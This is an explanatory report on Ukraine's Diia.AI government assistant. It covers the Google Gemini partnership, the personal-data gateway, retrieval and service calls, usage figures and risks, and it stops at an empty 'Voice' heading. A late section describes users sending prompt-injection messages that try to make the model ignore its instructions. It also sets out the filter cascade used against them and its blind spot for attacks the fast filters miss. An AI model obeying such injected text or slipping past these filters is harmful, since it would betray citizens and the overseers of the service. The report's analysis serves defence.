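# Ukraine's digital ministry, Google and the AI assistant in the Diia app

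## What the ministry and Google discussed

In May 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation reported that it had met representatives of Google to discuss artificial intelligence in state services. The ministry runs Diia, the state app and web portal where about 23 million people keep official documents and apply for public services. Diia's AI assistant runs on a Google model. The two sides discussed the servers the assistant needs, the state's plans for its own computing, and the laws that such systems require.

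The Ukrainian trade magazine Компьютерное Обозрение summarised the ministry's announcement on 22 May 2026, in *Google допомагає Мінцифрі інтегрувати штучний інтелект у державні сервіси* ("Google helps the Ministry of Digital Transformation integrate artificial intelligence into state services"). The assistant had existed since autumn 2025 as a chat on the web portal. On 14 May 2026 the ministry launched a version in the mobile app that can carry out services as well as answer questions about them, which is why the ministry calls it an agent. Servers were of interest because many more people were about to use the assistant, and it depended on computing capacity that Google provided free.

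The ministry dates from 2019. *Кінець епохи Мінцифри?* (Економічна правда, 2026) described it as more than an ordinary department because it moved services into Diia, created registers and tried to make the rest of the state work faster. The ministry now wants to build an "agentic state", a government that offers people a service before they ask for it. Diia.AI, the ministry's name for the AI features on the portal and in the app, is the first large piece of that plan.

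### Models, tokens and servers

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text. Its makers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well what comes next in a text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Roman Kyslyi, who heads the ministry's AI centre, told the journalist Шевченко (2026), in *Від цього залежить наше майбутнє*, that a model trained on too little of a language builds words from small fragments, which produces the stilted phrasing readers have learned to recognise. Cloud companies usually charge for a model by the number of tokens it reads and writes.

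The ministry and Google discussed servers for Diia.AI, which concern running a model, and Ukrainian texts and copyright, which concern training one. During training, the makers set the model's weights. For a large model this can occupy thousands of processors for weeks, but then it is over until the next version. Running the model means using those fixed weights to compute an answer to each request, so the cost rises with every user and continues for as long as the service does.

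Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The usual hardware is the GPU, a chip originally designed for computer graphics that performs many multiplications at once. A government can buy GPUs, which it must then house, power and cool, or it can rent time on someone else's. With cloud computing, the rental option, a company such as Google keeps the machines in its data centres and customers use them over the internet. The ministry reaches its Google model through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for organisations.

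Google has two families of models with confusingly similar names, and Ukraine uses both.

- Gemini is the family behind the assistant in Diia. Google keeps the weights. The ministry's system sends text to Google's servers and gets text back.
- Gemma is an open-weight family: Google publishes the weights, and anyone may download them, run the model on their own machines and train it further. Siaivo, the national language model that the ministry is building with the mobile operator Kyivstar, starts from Gemma.

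When a model runs only on its owner's servers, the owner controls the price, the capacity and which versions customers can use. A downloaded model keeps working whatever its maker later decides, but someone has to supply the GPUs to run it, and the best open models have tended to trail the best closed ones. Kyslyi told Shevchenko that Ukrainian products can hardly compete with the big OpenAI or Anthropic models on answer quality, though he thinks open models are now good enough for most tasks.

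### The agenda

Of the items on the agenda, only Google's grant of cloud resources was already in place. The project runs on those resources in its first phase. Компьютерное Обозрение reported no new commitment from Google at the meeting, so the "new stage of cooperation" in the title of the ministry's notice describes talks and plans more than a deal.

The ministry negotiated with Google for additional resources and special terms of support. It is unclear what those terms would include. They might mean engineers on call or a discount after the grant runs out, which would have very different effects on the state budget.

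Meanwhile the ministry was working out how many servers the assistant needs at peak load. Demand for state services comes in bursts, so a system with enough capacity for an average hour will slow down or fail when, for example, a new benefit opens. Компьютерное Обозрение reported that the calculation was still in progress, for a mass launch that had to work quickly and without failures. The ministry was therefore asking Google for more capacity before it had settled how much it needed, which is not unreasonable for a service that had been in the app for about a week.

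Hybrid hosting had reached technical testing. The ministry plans to move part of the load to its own servers with processors for AI work and leave the rest on outside clouds. The tests are to show how best to divide the data between them. A few months earlier, in Google's *A Vision for AI in Government* (2025), Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister, had used "hybrid" more narrowly, for an arrangement in which Gemini does the AI work in Google's cloud while state systems hide citizens' identities from it. The May 2026 plan would run some of the AI work itself on state machines. Since Google does not publish Gemini's weights, that work would most likely need a different model.

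The legal items were further from completion. A working group in the Verkhovna Rada, Ukraine's parliament, is drafting the legal framework for AI, guided by three EU laws: the AI Act, which sets safety rules for AI systems; the Digital Services Act, which covers the duties of online platforms; and the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest platforms. The ministry does not want to copy these laws wholesale. It cites advice from the European Commission to build Ukraine's institutions first and to deal flexibly with developers.

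Data for training is a narrower legal problem. Ukrainian law has no clear rule that lets developers analyse texts and data freely, which European law allows under certain conditions. The ministry was preparing targeted amendments to civil legislation that would allow such analysis while protecting authors. Google had a stake in this part of the conversation because it trains models on text, and the EU already applies the Digital Markets Act to its parent company. Nothing in the published account suggests that Google asked for any particular wording, but the government has a conflict of interest to manage because it depends on Google's free servers while drafting rules for Google's industry.

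The last item was the national AI strategy, a government document meant to help attract private, state and donor money. It is to contain a step-by-step plan, a budget and an estimate of the computing infrastructure the country will need over several years. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні на період до 2030 року* ("Strategy for the development of artificial intelligence in Ukraine to 2030") has blank spaces for the date and number of the government's approval. The ministry's draft plan of measures includes a June 2028 deadline for making its testing scheme for AI and blockchain products permanent and putting at least 200 projects through trials.

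Компьютерное Обозрение's account of the meeting does not give its date, the names of those present, or the value and expiry date of the cloud grant, and it does not mention a contract. A month later, on 26 June 2026, the magazine's *Google.org надасть грант на 5 млн дол. для масштабування системи «Обрій»* put Google's earlier grants for the AI projects in Diia and in Mriia, the state's education app, at more than $3.5 million. The magazine did not divide that sum between the two apps or specify how much was cloud capacity and how much was cash, so it cannot be used as the cost of running Diia.AI.

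### Google's earlier work with the ministry

By the time of the May meeting the two sides had a year of joint AI projects behind them.

- 19 May 2025: the ministry announced a training programme for civil servants in *Artificial intelligence for civil servants* (2025). Google and CDTO Campus, a training partner, were to teach staff of government agencies to use AI at work, in two or three online sessions for each ministry, starting in June.
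- 29 September 2025: the ministry announced that the assistant on the Diia portal ran on Gemini, as Komersant Ukrainian reported in *Ukraine launches state AI on Google Gemini* (2025). The ministry's English version, *Uniting with Global Tech Leaders for AI Development* (2025), followed on 9 October. It specified the model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and added that AI tools in Mriia and on the learning site Diia.Osvita would also use Gemini.
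- 1 December 2025: the ministry announced the choice of Gemma for the national language model, a date that appears in the news list of its page *Be part of the history of Ukrainian artificial intelligence*. The Gaze, in *Ukraine Develops Independent AI System Using Google Open Framework*, citing Reuters, added that the first training would take place on Google's computers and that the finished model would move to local servers.
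- 3 March 2026: the ministry publicised a case study that Google had released about Diia.AI, in *A global case study from Google* (2026). It also announced that the assistant would soon come to the mobile app.

Over those months Google first taught officials, then supplied the model behind a public service, and then provided the starting point for a model that may one day replace it. British and Swiss aid programmes also supported the development of Diia.AI, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine. Google benefits at least partly through its reputation, because it can show other governments a working national assistant. In the conversation that Google published in October 2025, Marcus Jadotte, a vice-president of Google Cloud, invited Fedorov to advise other governments, and his main advice was to work closely with technology partners. Nearly all public information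 about the cooperation comes from the ministry and Google. It is good evidence of what they launched and when, but weaker evidence of how well the arrangement serves the state.

### The Ministry of Economy's separate partnership

Google is also supporting Obrii, a digital labour-market platform that people can reach through Diia. The Ministry of Economy developed it with the Ministry of Digital Transformation. On 25 June 2026, at the Ukraine Recovery Conference in Gdańsk, Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, presented a $5 million grant for the platform. The grant is meant to pay for AI that matches vacancies to a person's skills and location and recommends retraining where workers are scarce. Компьютерное Обозрение reported a target of 5 million registered users by the end of 2027, and 100,000 people who have found work through the platform.

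In September 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Economy announced a wider partnership with Google. Компьютерное Обозрение set out the plans on 21 September in *Мінекономіки та Google розширюють співпрацю у сфері штучного інтелекту*. By the end of 2026, people should be able to complete the whole hiring process in Diia, from the job offer to the signed contract and the entry in state registers. Each user is to get an Obrii ID, a profile of their experience and qualifications that AI will use to suggest jobs. Personal job-search support should follow by mid-2027. The ministry and Google also want to extend AI for Business, their existing programme for small and medium-sized firms. The article mentioned neither a signed agreement nor a new sum of money.

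The partnership does not directly concern servers for Diia.AI, and the Obrii grant does not count towards them. The two efforts do overlap on copyright law. The Ministry of Economy is preparing its own amendments on the use of protected works for data analysis and model training. In May, the digital ministry had promised to close the same legal gap through civil legislation.

### The officials

Mykhailo Fedorov led the Ministry of Digital Transformation from its creation in 2019 until January 2026, when he became defence minister. The Gemini and Gemma decisions both date from his tenure at the digital ministry. He lost the defence post in the July 2026 change of government, which Радио Свобода covered in *«Вся катавасия, чтобы избавиться от Федорова». Отставка министра обороны Украины*.

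Fedorov's deputy, Oleksandr Borniakov, became acting minister and was in charge when the ministry met Google in May. He never became full minister. Економічна правда attributed this to a campaign of criticism that made it hard to find the votes in parliament, and argued that much of the ministry's influence had depended on Fedorov's political weight and direct access to the president. If that is right, it matters for the May agenda, because an AI law and a new rule on training data both need parliament's votes.

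Parliament appointed Oksana Ferchuk head of the digital ministry in July 2026. She had worked in telecoms and logistics companies before joining the Defence Ministry as an adviser in 2022, and was deputy defence minister for digital transformation immediately before her appointment. She is the first head from outside Fedorov's original team, but three weeks into the job she had kept his deputies and the existing strategy, according to Економічна правда's *Знала Арахамію ще до війни* (2026). She was still in office on 9 November 2026, when she named "sovereign" AI, roughly AI under the country's own control, among the ministry's next priorities (Ферчук, *Створюємо технологічне майбутнє під час війни*, 2026).

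The Chief AI Officer, who also runs the ministry's AI centre, is the most important official for Diia.AI after the minister. Danylo Tsvok held the post when the ministry chose Gemma. He told Intelligent CIO Europe that the choice depended on how well a model already handled Ukrainian and how controllable it was. Kyslyi held the post by 10 June 2026. He had earned a doctorate in technical sciences, worked at Deloitte and Visa, and spent years doing unpaid research on computer processing of Ukrainian. In his first interview, he told Shevchenko that personal and other data must stay in Ukraine, so the ministry is building its own AI infrastructure with the chipmaker NVIDIA.

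## What the Diia assistant does and how much it is used

The two Diia.AI products provide different services. The portal chat became available to the public on 1 September 2025 and the app agent on 14 May 2026.

### The portal assistant

Fedorov announced the assistant in May 2025 and promised a test version on the portal for June, the ministry reported in *Diia will have an AI assistant for services* (2025). He wanted people to describe what had happened to them and leave the paperwork to the software. In his example, someone writes that a rocket has hit their house. The AI identifies eRestore, the state programme for damaged homes, as the service they need and guides them through sending photographs and applying to a commission.

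The version that opened on 1 September was more modest. It answered questions about services and could provide one of them, an income certificate, according to *New Diia.AI tool brings artificial intelligence help to Ukraine's e-government portal* (Kyrychenko, 2025). It could also look up some personal information, such as a person's insurance record, which shows how long they have paid social contributions. UNITED24 Media reported that Fedorov described it as an open beta, a test version anyone may try.

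By March 2026 the assistant gave guidance on more than 150 services. Income certificates were still the only service that people could complete in the chat, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026). A user types a request such as "Give me an income certificate", and the document arrives in their portal account and by email. In June, RBC-Ukraine's interviewer asked deputy minister Valeriia Koval when the portal chat would issue other documents. She gave no date and talked about voice instead.

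The ministry added voice to the assistant on 15 July 2026. The user presses a button and asks a question aloud, and the assistant speaks its answer and shows the same text on the screen. The ministry developed the feature with the speech company ElevenLabs, partly for people who find it hard to type or read from a screen. According to the ministry's *Just say your request* (2026), people could ask by voice for information about services, details of their own registered business, their insurance record and an income certificate. The text chat already offered all of these, so voice made the assistant easier to use but added no new services.

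### The app agent

The app agent started with three functions, which the ministry set out in *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026):

- A residence certificate for an adult, which the agent produces within minutes of a written request.
- A residence certificate for a child, which a parent can request in the same way.
- Payment of traffic fines. The agent sends a notice of a new fine to the chat, with a payment link.

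From 14 May, anyone could use the agent by updating the app and tapping a new icon, but the ministry said that it was in "open beta testing mode" and still learning, and asked people to try it with different requests. Since the agent was already public, it is a little odd that a week later the ministry was still working out the servers for a "mass launch", according to Компьютерное Обозрение's account of the Google meeting.

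The ministry has not defined "mass launch", but it probably meant a later stage, with the beta over and more services in the chat. *Million in a Week* (razomua.media, 2026) already put the agent's users at one million on 22 May, the day that account of the meeting appeared.

The ministry has since added functions. In July Koval listed several in a column for the news site 24 Канал: checking for traffic fines, displaying a child's birth certificate, sharing a vehicle's registration document, and donating to the armed forces. In September Kyslyi announced credit reports in *Від цифрової до агентивної держави* (2026), also a column for 24 Канал.

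Koval wrote that app users could already make these requests by voice. That was probably wrong, or at least premature, because Kyslyi said in September that voice worked on the portal and would come to the app soon. In October, the ministry said it aimed to add voice to the app by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026).

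### Answering a question and carrying out a service

Credit reports illustrate the difference. Ukrainians can get a free report from the Ukrainian Bureau of Credit Histories, a private company that keeps records of loans. An assistant that only answers questions would explain this and perhaps supply a link, leaving the user to find the bureau's service, log in and enter their details.

The app agent does most of that itself. Kyslyi described the steps that follow when a user asks for their credit history:

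1. The agent checks whether a free report is available to this person.
2. It takes their tax number from Diia, which has already verified it, so they do not have to type it.
3. It sends the request to the bureau.
4. It returns the finished report to the chat as a PDF.

If the person has already had this year's free report, the agent tells them when they can order the next one.

For many requests, the assistant does more than answer a question but does not complete the service. In Koval's example from the portal, a user asks for a criminal-record certificate, the assistant opens the right application page, and the user completes the application. The ministry counts traffic fines among the agent's services, but at launch the agent supplied a link and the user made the payment. In August 2026, Kyslyi's RBC-Ukraine column *Епоха AI-агентів* (2026) linked to a story whose headline said the AI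 in Diia would be able to pay fines itself.

In that column, Kyslyi distinguishes an ordinary chatbot, which follows a fixed script, from an agent, which understands context, makes decisions and carries out tasks. By that standard, Diia.AI is an agent for a few tasks and otherwise gives advice.

The difference between giving advice and acting for the user matters for safety as well as convenience. A user who receives advice still has to act on it and may notice a mistake, whereas an assistant that acts does so in the user's name, on systems where the user is already identified. Mistakes in the services chosen so far are fairly minor, since an unneeded residence certificate does little harm. A payment to the wrong place or a badly completed benefit application would be harder to undo.

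Koval told RBC-Ukraine how the planned "agentic state" could work after a birth. The system would detect the registration, and the agent would work out which benefits the family can receive and offer to apply for them together. Notices of traffic fines are a small working example. Kyslyi listed bigger cases, such as opening a business or moving to another city, as next steps.

Officials regularly call Diia.AI the first national AI agent in the world to provide government services. An entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, *Diia.AI* (2026), uses nearly the same words, but Ukraine's national contact point submitted it, so it is not independent support. Kyslyi's August column offers some indirect evidence for the claim. Several of his foreign examples are tools for officials, which are a different and less risky kind of project than letting the public order documents through a chat. About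 80% of Singapore's 150,000 civil servants use a system called Pair Chat, and Japan is rolling out its Gennai platform to about 180,000 government workers.

### How many people use it

All the usage figures originate with the ministry. For the portal assistant they run as follows:

- **First day, 1 September 2025:** 4,364 people sent 19,344 messages in 6,366 conversations. They obtained 425 income certificates, 23% of all those ordered that day. Fedorov gave these numbers, which appear in dev.ua's *Let's make Ukraine an AI-friendly state*.
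- **First two weeks:** 20,000 users and 64,000 messages, according to the ministry's March 2026 notice on Google's case study. The notice rounds the first-day share of certificates up to a quarter.
- **Late September 2025:** more than 35,000 users and more than 1,000 certificates, from dev.ua's *Over 35,000 Ukrainians have already used "Diia.AI"*.
- **March 2026:** more than 200,000 users and more than 6,000 certificates, as RBC-Ukraine reported.
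- **May 2026:** more than 350,000 users and about 2 million messages. Borniakov gave these totals at the ministry's summit in the middle of the month, according to glavnoe.in.ua (2026). EconoTimes attributed the same totals to a ministry update in June, so they seem to describe use up to May.

The app agent grew much faster:

- **First 24 hours:** 100,000 users, according to Koval.
- **By 22 May 2026:** one million, as razomua.media reported.
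- **By 4 June:** almost 2 million, again according to Koval.
- **First month:** 3 million. EconoTimes attributed this figure to the ministry in an article published in November.

The app's larger audience explains part of the difference. More than 24 million people use the Diia app and nearly 7 million use the portal, according to razomua.media's *Every second adult Ukrainian in the app* (2026). The app's audience is therefore about three and a half times as large, but the app's agent drew 23 times as many people on its first day. People are probably much more likely to try an assistant if its icon is in an app they already have on their phones than if it is a chat on a website.

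The ministry has not explained what it means by a user. The word could cover everyone who opened the chat, everyone who sent a message, or only those who received a service. EconoTimes wrote that the 3 million had used the agent to generate records and pay fines, but it seems unlikely that all of them completed a service. Koval's earlier totals for the app were of people who had used the assistant, and many of them were presumably just trying it out.

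The number of certificates issued gives a better idea of what people did, at least on the portal. By March 2026 the assistant had issued about three income certificates for every 100 users, so on the portal it has worked mostly as an adviser. The low ratio doesn't mean it failed the other users, since most people had no need of an income certificate and may have got a good answer to some other question.

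The chat's share of certificates also seems to have fallen since the first day. If 425 certificates were 23% of the total, Ukrainians ordered roughly 1,850 that day through all channels. If that was a typical day, they would have ordered more than 300,000 over the next six months, and the 6,000 from the chat would be about 2% of them. This estimate rests on one day, and launch day may have been unusual. Still, the chat would have had to issue more than ten times as many certificates to keep its 23% share.

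Adding the two products' users together would double-count anyone who tried the portal assistant in autumn and the app agent in May, and nobody outside the ministry knows how many such people there are. Messages and certificates are also different units, since one person can send dozens of messages about a single document.

In November 2026 Ferchuk said Diia.AI had "helped" 3.7 million people in 100 days, but she did not give separate figures for the portal and the app. If the number covers only people who used Diia.AI during those 100 days, use did not fall much after the first month. If it is a running total since launch, growth has slowed sharply, because the app agent alone had reached 3 million by mid-June. Her wording suggests the first reading, but a monthly count of active users would show which is correct.

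### Evidence of quality

No accuracy rate or independent test of the answers has been published for either product. The ministry has not released the share of requests that end in a completed service or the number of complaints. In May 2026 razomua.media pointed out that the ministry reported reach and speed but not errors, and had not explained how a person could appeal against the agent's actions.

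The ministry does collect some feedback from portal users, who can like or dislike each response or leave a comment for the developers. Publishing the totals would be a start, though user ratings are limited because a person who asks whether they qualify for a benefit usually cannot tell if the answer is wrong.

Wrong advice may well be a bigger risk than wrong certificates. The contents of a certificate presumably come from a state register, so the model has little opportunity to invent someone's income, but it writes the advice itself. If it wrongly tells a family that they cannot claim a payment, they may never apply, and there will be no faulty document to reveal the error. It would be useful to ask the assistant a few hundred realistic questions and have specialists check the answers against the rules.

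The success rate in circulation is for a different product, the AI consultant in Diia's support service. Babel's *More than half of the requests in “Diia” are already processed* reports that the consultant began as a ChatGPT-based tool on Telegram, Viber and Facebook Messenger. It first covered about 45 services. razomua.media's *Diia's AI processed over 1 million requests* later reported that it covered more than 165, replied in about five seconds on average and handled roughly 90% of inquiries without a human operator. Some former operators now train the system and check its responses.

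News reports often conflate the portal assistant with the support consultant. RBC-Ukraine put the 90% figure in its article about the portal assistant, and ZN.UA's *Дія.АI навчилася розуміти голосові запити користувачів* (2026) included an earlier figure of 85% in its history of Diia.AI. Even for the support consultant, the number measures how often staff did not have to step in, so someone who gave up after a wrong answer might count the same as someone who got help.

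### AI in other state services

Outside Diia, the ministry's AI projects are mostly at earlier stages. On 5 June 2026 Daily News reported that the government had allowed the ministry to introduce AI on the platform used by administrative service centres, where Ukrainians apply for documents in person. The AI is supposed to automate some of the staff's work, speed up service and help train staff. The permission does not mean that all centres already have it.

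The courts project was in development and testing in March 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence in courts and Diia* (2026), the ministry announced that it would work with Beyond.pl, a Polish data-centre company, on models that help prepare draft court decisions. A month earlier, in *A year of AI-driven transformation*, it had written about AI in the courts in the future tense. Neither announcement named a court using such a model on real cases. The word "draft" implies that a judge would still decide, although a judge with a heavy caseload may find it easier to accept a fluent draft than to question it. The lack of published error rates would matter much more for court decisions than for residence certificates.

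According to razomua.media, the ministry reported in May 2026 that AI had cut the time its lawyers need to check regulations from several weeks to 72 hours. The ministry is also developing a tool to analyse the 30,000 EU legal acts Ukraine needs to work through as it prepares for membership.

The status of the AI tutor for schoolchildren in Mriia is less clear. Ferchuk reported in November 2026 that Mriia had more than a million users from 737 schools, but that figure covers the whole app, so we can't tell from it how many pupils have access to the tutor or whether the tutor has moved beyond testing.

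## How a request reaches Google's model and comes back

A request to Diia.AI passes through both Diia's and Google's servers. Diia's servers hold the user's login and can query the state registers. Google's servers run Gemini, the model that interprets the user's message. The ministry wants Gemini to interpret requests without receiving users' identities, so it put a filter, called the gateway, between the user and the model.

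The ministry has not published a full technical description. The most detailed account is *Diia.AI* (December 2025) by Kitsoft, the Ukrainian IT company that connected the assistant to the portal's services. It describes the portal and was written five months before the app agent existed, so applying it to the app involves some guesswork. Interviews with officials and summaries of engineers' conference talks fill some of the gaps.

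### One request, step by step

Suppose an adult wants a residence certificate.

1. The user logs in and consents to using the assistant. Kitsoft documented both for the portal. App users have presumably logged in already.
2. The user writes something like "I need a residence certificate". A filter called a guardrail checks every message for harmful or suspicious content, as Fedorov explained in his own article on *Diia.AI*.
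3. The gateway takes out personal data. All the accounts agree on this, though they differ on the method. It is unclear whether this happens before or after the guardrail check.
4. The remaining text goes to Gemini on Vertex AI, through servers in the European Union. Marchandon and Lo Nostro (2026), in *Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider control, official says*, reported the location after talking to Kyslyi. They did not name the country.
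5. Gemini returns either an answer or the service to run. Kitsoft described this for the portal. For the app it is an inference.
6. Diia's systems fetch the person's data from the state register and generate the document. Kitsoft documented this in general terms. It is an inference that the software checks the request first.
7. The user downloads the certificate in the chat. This is documented for the app by Dovhaniuk, in *"Diia" launched its own AI agent in the application*, who added that parents can tick one child or all of their children.

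When a user gets a new traffic fine, Diia posts it to the chat without being asked, with the amount, the date and details of the violation. After the user pays, a receipt arrives in the chat. An ordinary program could do all this without a language model, by checking for new fines and filling in a template. If it works this way, Google's servers may not be involved unless the user asks a question about the fine.

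Google operates the servers, regardless of where they are located. In *Ukrainian cyber resilience in focus* (2026), the ministry also said that Gemini processes requests without storing user data, but outsiders can't check that. The gateway is useful partly because it makes this assurance less important. Text with no personal data would do little harm if Google did keep it.

The portal assistant originally ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, part of Google's faster, cheaper line of models, which makes sense for a chat that must answer many people quickly. When the app agent launched in May 2026, the ministry called its model only "Gemini", so the version is not public. A new version can answer the same question differently, so the ministry would need to repeat its tests after each change.

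### What the gateway takes out, and what it might miss

There are three descriptions of how the gateway works:

- Kitsoft described complete removal. Only the essence of a request reaches the model, for example that the user wants to open a business.
- Borniakov told a developers' conference in May 2026 that intermediary software encodes the personal data, sends the codes to the model and decodes the reply. His remarks appear in dev.ua's *People just sat there and attacked us*.
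- Apolitical, a network for public servants, described neutral placeholders. The system swaps identifying details for stand-ins and restores the real ones after the model has replied. Apolitical wrote its case study with help from AI, so the finer points deserve some caution.

Borniakov and Apolitical were probably describing the same method. A language model can do very little with text that is encrypted in the strict sense, but it can handle a sentence in which a code replaces a name. Kitsoft describes a stricter method, in which only the gist leaves Diia. The system may use both methods, or the design may have changed between December and May.

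The difference matters for anyone who writes more than one line. Take an invented message:

"I'm Nadiia Moroz, tax number 1234567890, from 12 Sadova Street. My husband was the only vet in our village. He died at the front in March, and our twins are two. What payments can we get?"

The tax number is the easiest part to catch, because Ukrainian tax numbers have ten digits and follow a fixed pattern. The street address is nearly as easy. The name is harder, because Ukrainian names change their endings with grammar and many are also ordinary words, such as *nadiia* (hope) and *moroz* (frost). Software that uses the surrounding words will usually recognise names, but it could miss one in a hurried message without capital letters.

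If placeholders replaced the sender's name, tax number and address, Google's servers would receive PERSON, NUMBER and ADDRESS instead, with the rest of the message unchanged. The message would still describe a village's only vet, who died at the front in March and left two-year-old twins. Anyone from the village would recognize the family, and a stranger could perhaps find them through a local obituary.

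The gateway has to keep some of these details because the answer depends on them. The husband's job is irrelevant, but his death in service and the children's ages probably determine what the family can claim. A good gateway would send something like "The user's spouse died in military service. The user has two children aged two. Which payments are available?" This is close to Kitsoft's description. But rewriting a message this way requires software that can interpret it, and that software would have to run inside Diia. Nobody has publicly explained what does the rewriting.

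A long conversation can also identify someone even when no single message does. A person might mention their village in one message, their job in the next and their injury in a third, and a gateway that cleans each message separately would let all three through.

The ministry says that Gemini works only with anonymised information. This is a fair description of a plain request for a certificate, which contains almost nothing personal, but it would be true of the widow's message only if the gateway rewrote the text. The ministry has not published how often personal details get through the gateway. It could measure this fairly easily by sending in several thousand invented messages and counting the names, numbers and identifying combinations of details that remain.

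The gateway also does not affect the chat histories that Diia saves as text so that users can return to them. The ministry's April 2026 guidelines, *Від ШІ-асистентів до ШІ-агентів* ("From AI assistants to AI agents"), recommend that organisations log every incoming request, response and call to another system. Investigators would need these logs after a mistake. But the logs could also become a large record of people's debts, injuries and bereavements, which is presumably why the guidelines recommend time limits on storing them.

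### From the model to the registers

Gemini's training data includes some information about Ukrainian public services, but much of it may be incomplete or out of date. Diia.AI therefore looks up official information before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In the conference talk *Houston, We Have a Hallucination*, Dmytro Ovcharenko, technical director of the ministry's AI centre, presented this method as the main defence against invented answers. Denys Korovin, a product manager at the centre, listed it in *AI as a Product* as part of the portal assistant's design.

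In this kind of system, software searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question. It then sends the question and those passages to the model, with instructions to base the answer on the passages. If the rules for a benefit change, staff can edit the benefit's description in the documents, and the next answer can reflect the change without retraining.

Fedorov wrote that Gemini had also been fine-tuned on Diia's services. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights, though he may have been using the term loosely. Looking up benefit rules works better than training a model on them, because the rules change and the trained model keeps the old ones.

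The assistant needs a different connection to carry out a service. For this, Kitsoft used the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for describing software functions to a language model. The description lists the services, the details each one needs and the result it returns. The model chooses a service and fills in the details, producing a short structured call that another program can read.

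Tsvok showed what a user sees in an onstage demonstration, recorded in GoTranscript's *Ukraine's Diia App Powers a New 'Agentic State'*. In the demonstration, a man asks aloud for an income certificate for "the quarter that was before the previous one", and the assistant orders one for the third quarter of 2025. The language model's role is to turn that phrase into a service and a period. The call needs to contain little more than "income certificate, third quarter, 2025".

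Ordinary software can check a call like that before acting on it, confirming that the service is on the list, the quarter is over and the user has logged in. It makes the same checks every time it receives the same call, whereas Gemini, as Fedorov acknowledged, may answer identical questions differently. Kitsoft has not listed the checks that Diia makes. Its platform, Liquio, already runs the portal's ordinary online services and holds the sequence of steps for each, so the assistant most likely uses the checks those services already had.

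The user's identity should come from the login, never from the chat. Kyslyi said that for credit reports, the agent takes the tax number from Diia. If the software accepted a typed number, a user could enter a neighbour's and receive the neighbour's document.

Register data stays out of Google's cloud, according to *Diia AI Assistant* (2025), an entry Ukraine submitted to the OECD. When a user asks about their insurance record, Gemini produces a general reply, and Diia adds the personal details on its own servers. This protects privacy but limits the advice. Gemini can explain the income limit for a benefit, but it can't compare the limit with the user's income in the tax register. Either Diia's own software has to make the comparison or the user has to type in the figure, which then has to get through the gateway. The planned "agentic state" will require Diia to do a lot of this work itself.

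### Confirming a payment

Under the ministry's guidelines, an AI agent should stop and wait for a person's click before any financial operation, and should never confirm a payment without the explicit consent of someone authorised to give it. The guidelines rank AI systems by autonomy, from level 0 to level V, and list Diia.AI as an example of level III. At that level, a system works within set limits under human supervision and needs confirmation for irreversible actions.

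A payment is harder to undo than a certificate, and the request for it may be ambiguous. Someone who writes "sort out my fine" might want to pay it, see the evidence or contest it. A model that guesses wrong two times in a hundred would be tolerable for certificates, but it would regularly make payments that users didn't want.

The click protects users only if the screen shows the amount, the recipient and the fine being paid. These details should come from the register, not from text the model wrote, and the payment software should then carry out exactly what the user saw. The guidelines also warn about people approving things without really checking them. Requiring confirmation for every trivial action would teach users to do this, so it makes sense to require it only for actions with consequences.

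If the agent starts paying fines itself, the confirmation screen will have to replace the human decision that following a payment link involves now.

### What can go wrong

A wrong answer about entitlements can sound convincing, and the guidelines treat a plausible invention as more dangerous than an obvious error because readers are less likely to question it. The ministry's safeguards are the lookup of official descriptions and the feedback buttons under each answer. The lookup reduces invention but doesn't eliminate it, because the search may return the wrong passage or the model may misread what it finds.

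The ministry has tested the assistant. Apolitical reported pilot programmes before the public launch, and Fedorov and Ovcharenko said that testing AI assistants takes four times the resources of developing them, according to dev.ua's *Social engineering is more dangerous than DDoS*. The ministry has not released the results. Apolitical put user satisfaction in the initial rollout above 80%, which suggests that people liked using the chat but, like other user ratings, is weak evidence of accuracy.

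The assistant can also choose the wrong service. Tsvok's demonstration included a resident whose lift kept stopping during power cuts. The assistant found a programme that helps apartment buildings buy generators and batteries. The match was clever, but a single tenant presumably can't apply for a whole building, and the man may just have wanted someone to call. Two things limit the harm: the model can only order services on a fixed list, and users can see which document has arrived. But the model can still pick a listed service that is wrong for the person. The ministry has not published how often this happens.

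Since the first day, some users have written messages intended to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Borniakov said that a very large share of the portal's requests were attacks and that the ministry had to add another layer of protection. He put the total at more than 6 million requests, which is hard to reconcile with the 2 million messages he reported at the ministry's summit that month. Perhaps the larger figure includes messages that the filters blocked.

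Volodymyr Holomb, an engineer at the state enterprise that develops Diia, outlined the defence in *Defence-in-Depth*. His team found that off-the-shelf filters worked much less well in practice than in laboratory tests. Having a large language model judge every message would have worked better but cost too much. The team instead built a cascade in which small, fast programs sort most of the messages and a large model examines only those that need a closer look. According to Apolitical, the protections were developed specifically for Ukrainian.

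The cascade is a sensible compromise, but the fast programs select what reaches the large model, so an attack they fail to flag never receives the careful check. A filter can also block honest requests. In a country at war, many of these mention explosions, weapons and deaths, and blocking them would shut out people who badly need help.

Thousands of mischievous users have in effect put this defence through a test that most government chatbots haven't had. The results are unknown because the ministry hasn't published the share of attempts it blocked or any account of successful attacks. The separation between the model and the registers probably matters more than the filters. If Gemini holds no personal data and Diia takes the user's identity from the login, someone who fools the model can make it write something embarrassing or order a service in their own name, but shouldn't be able to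 get another person's documents. That protection depends on the checks in Diia's software, which outsiders haven't been able to examine.

An outage can begin at Google, in the connection to it, in the gateway or in a state register. Ovcharenko described the system as fault-tolerant and named old registers among the difficulties his team faced. The ministry has not described a backup model for when Gemini is unreachable, or published a test of such a failure. Users can still order the same documents through Diia's ordinary menus if the registers are working and they remember where to find the menus.

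A broken gateway would need different treatment from the other faults, because the safe response is to stop sending messages to Google until someone has repaired it, even though this takes the chat down. It is not publicly known whether Diia.AI is set up to do this. The guidelines give an emergency stop the highest priority of all their technical controls, but they are advice to organisations and don't show which controls Diia.AI has.

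### Voice

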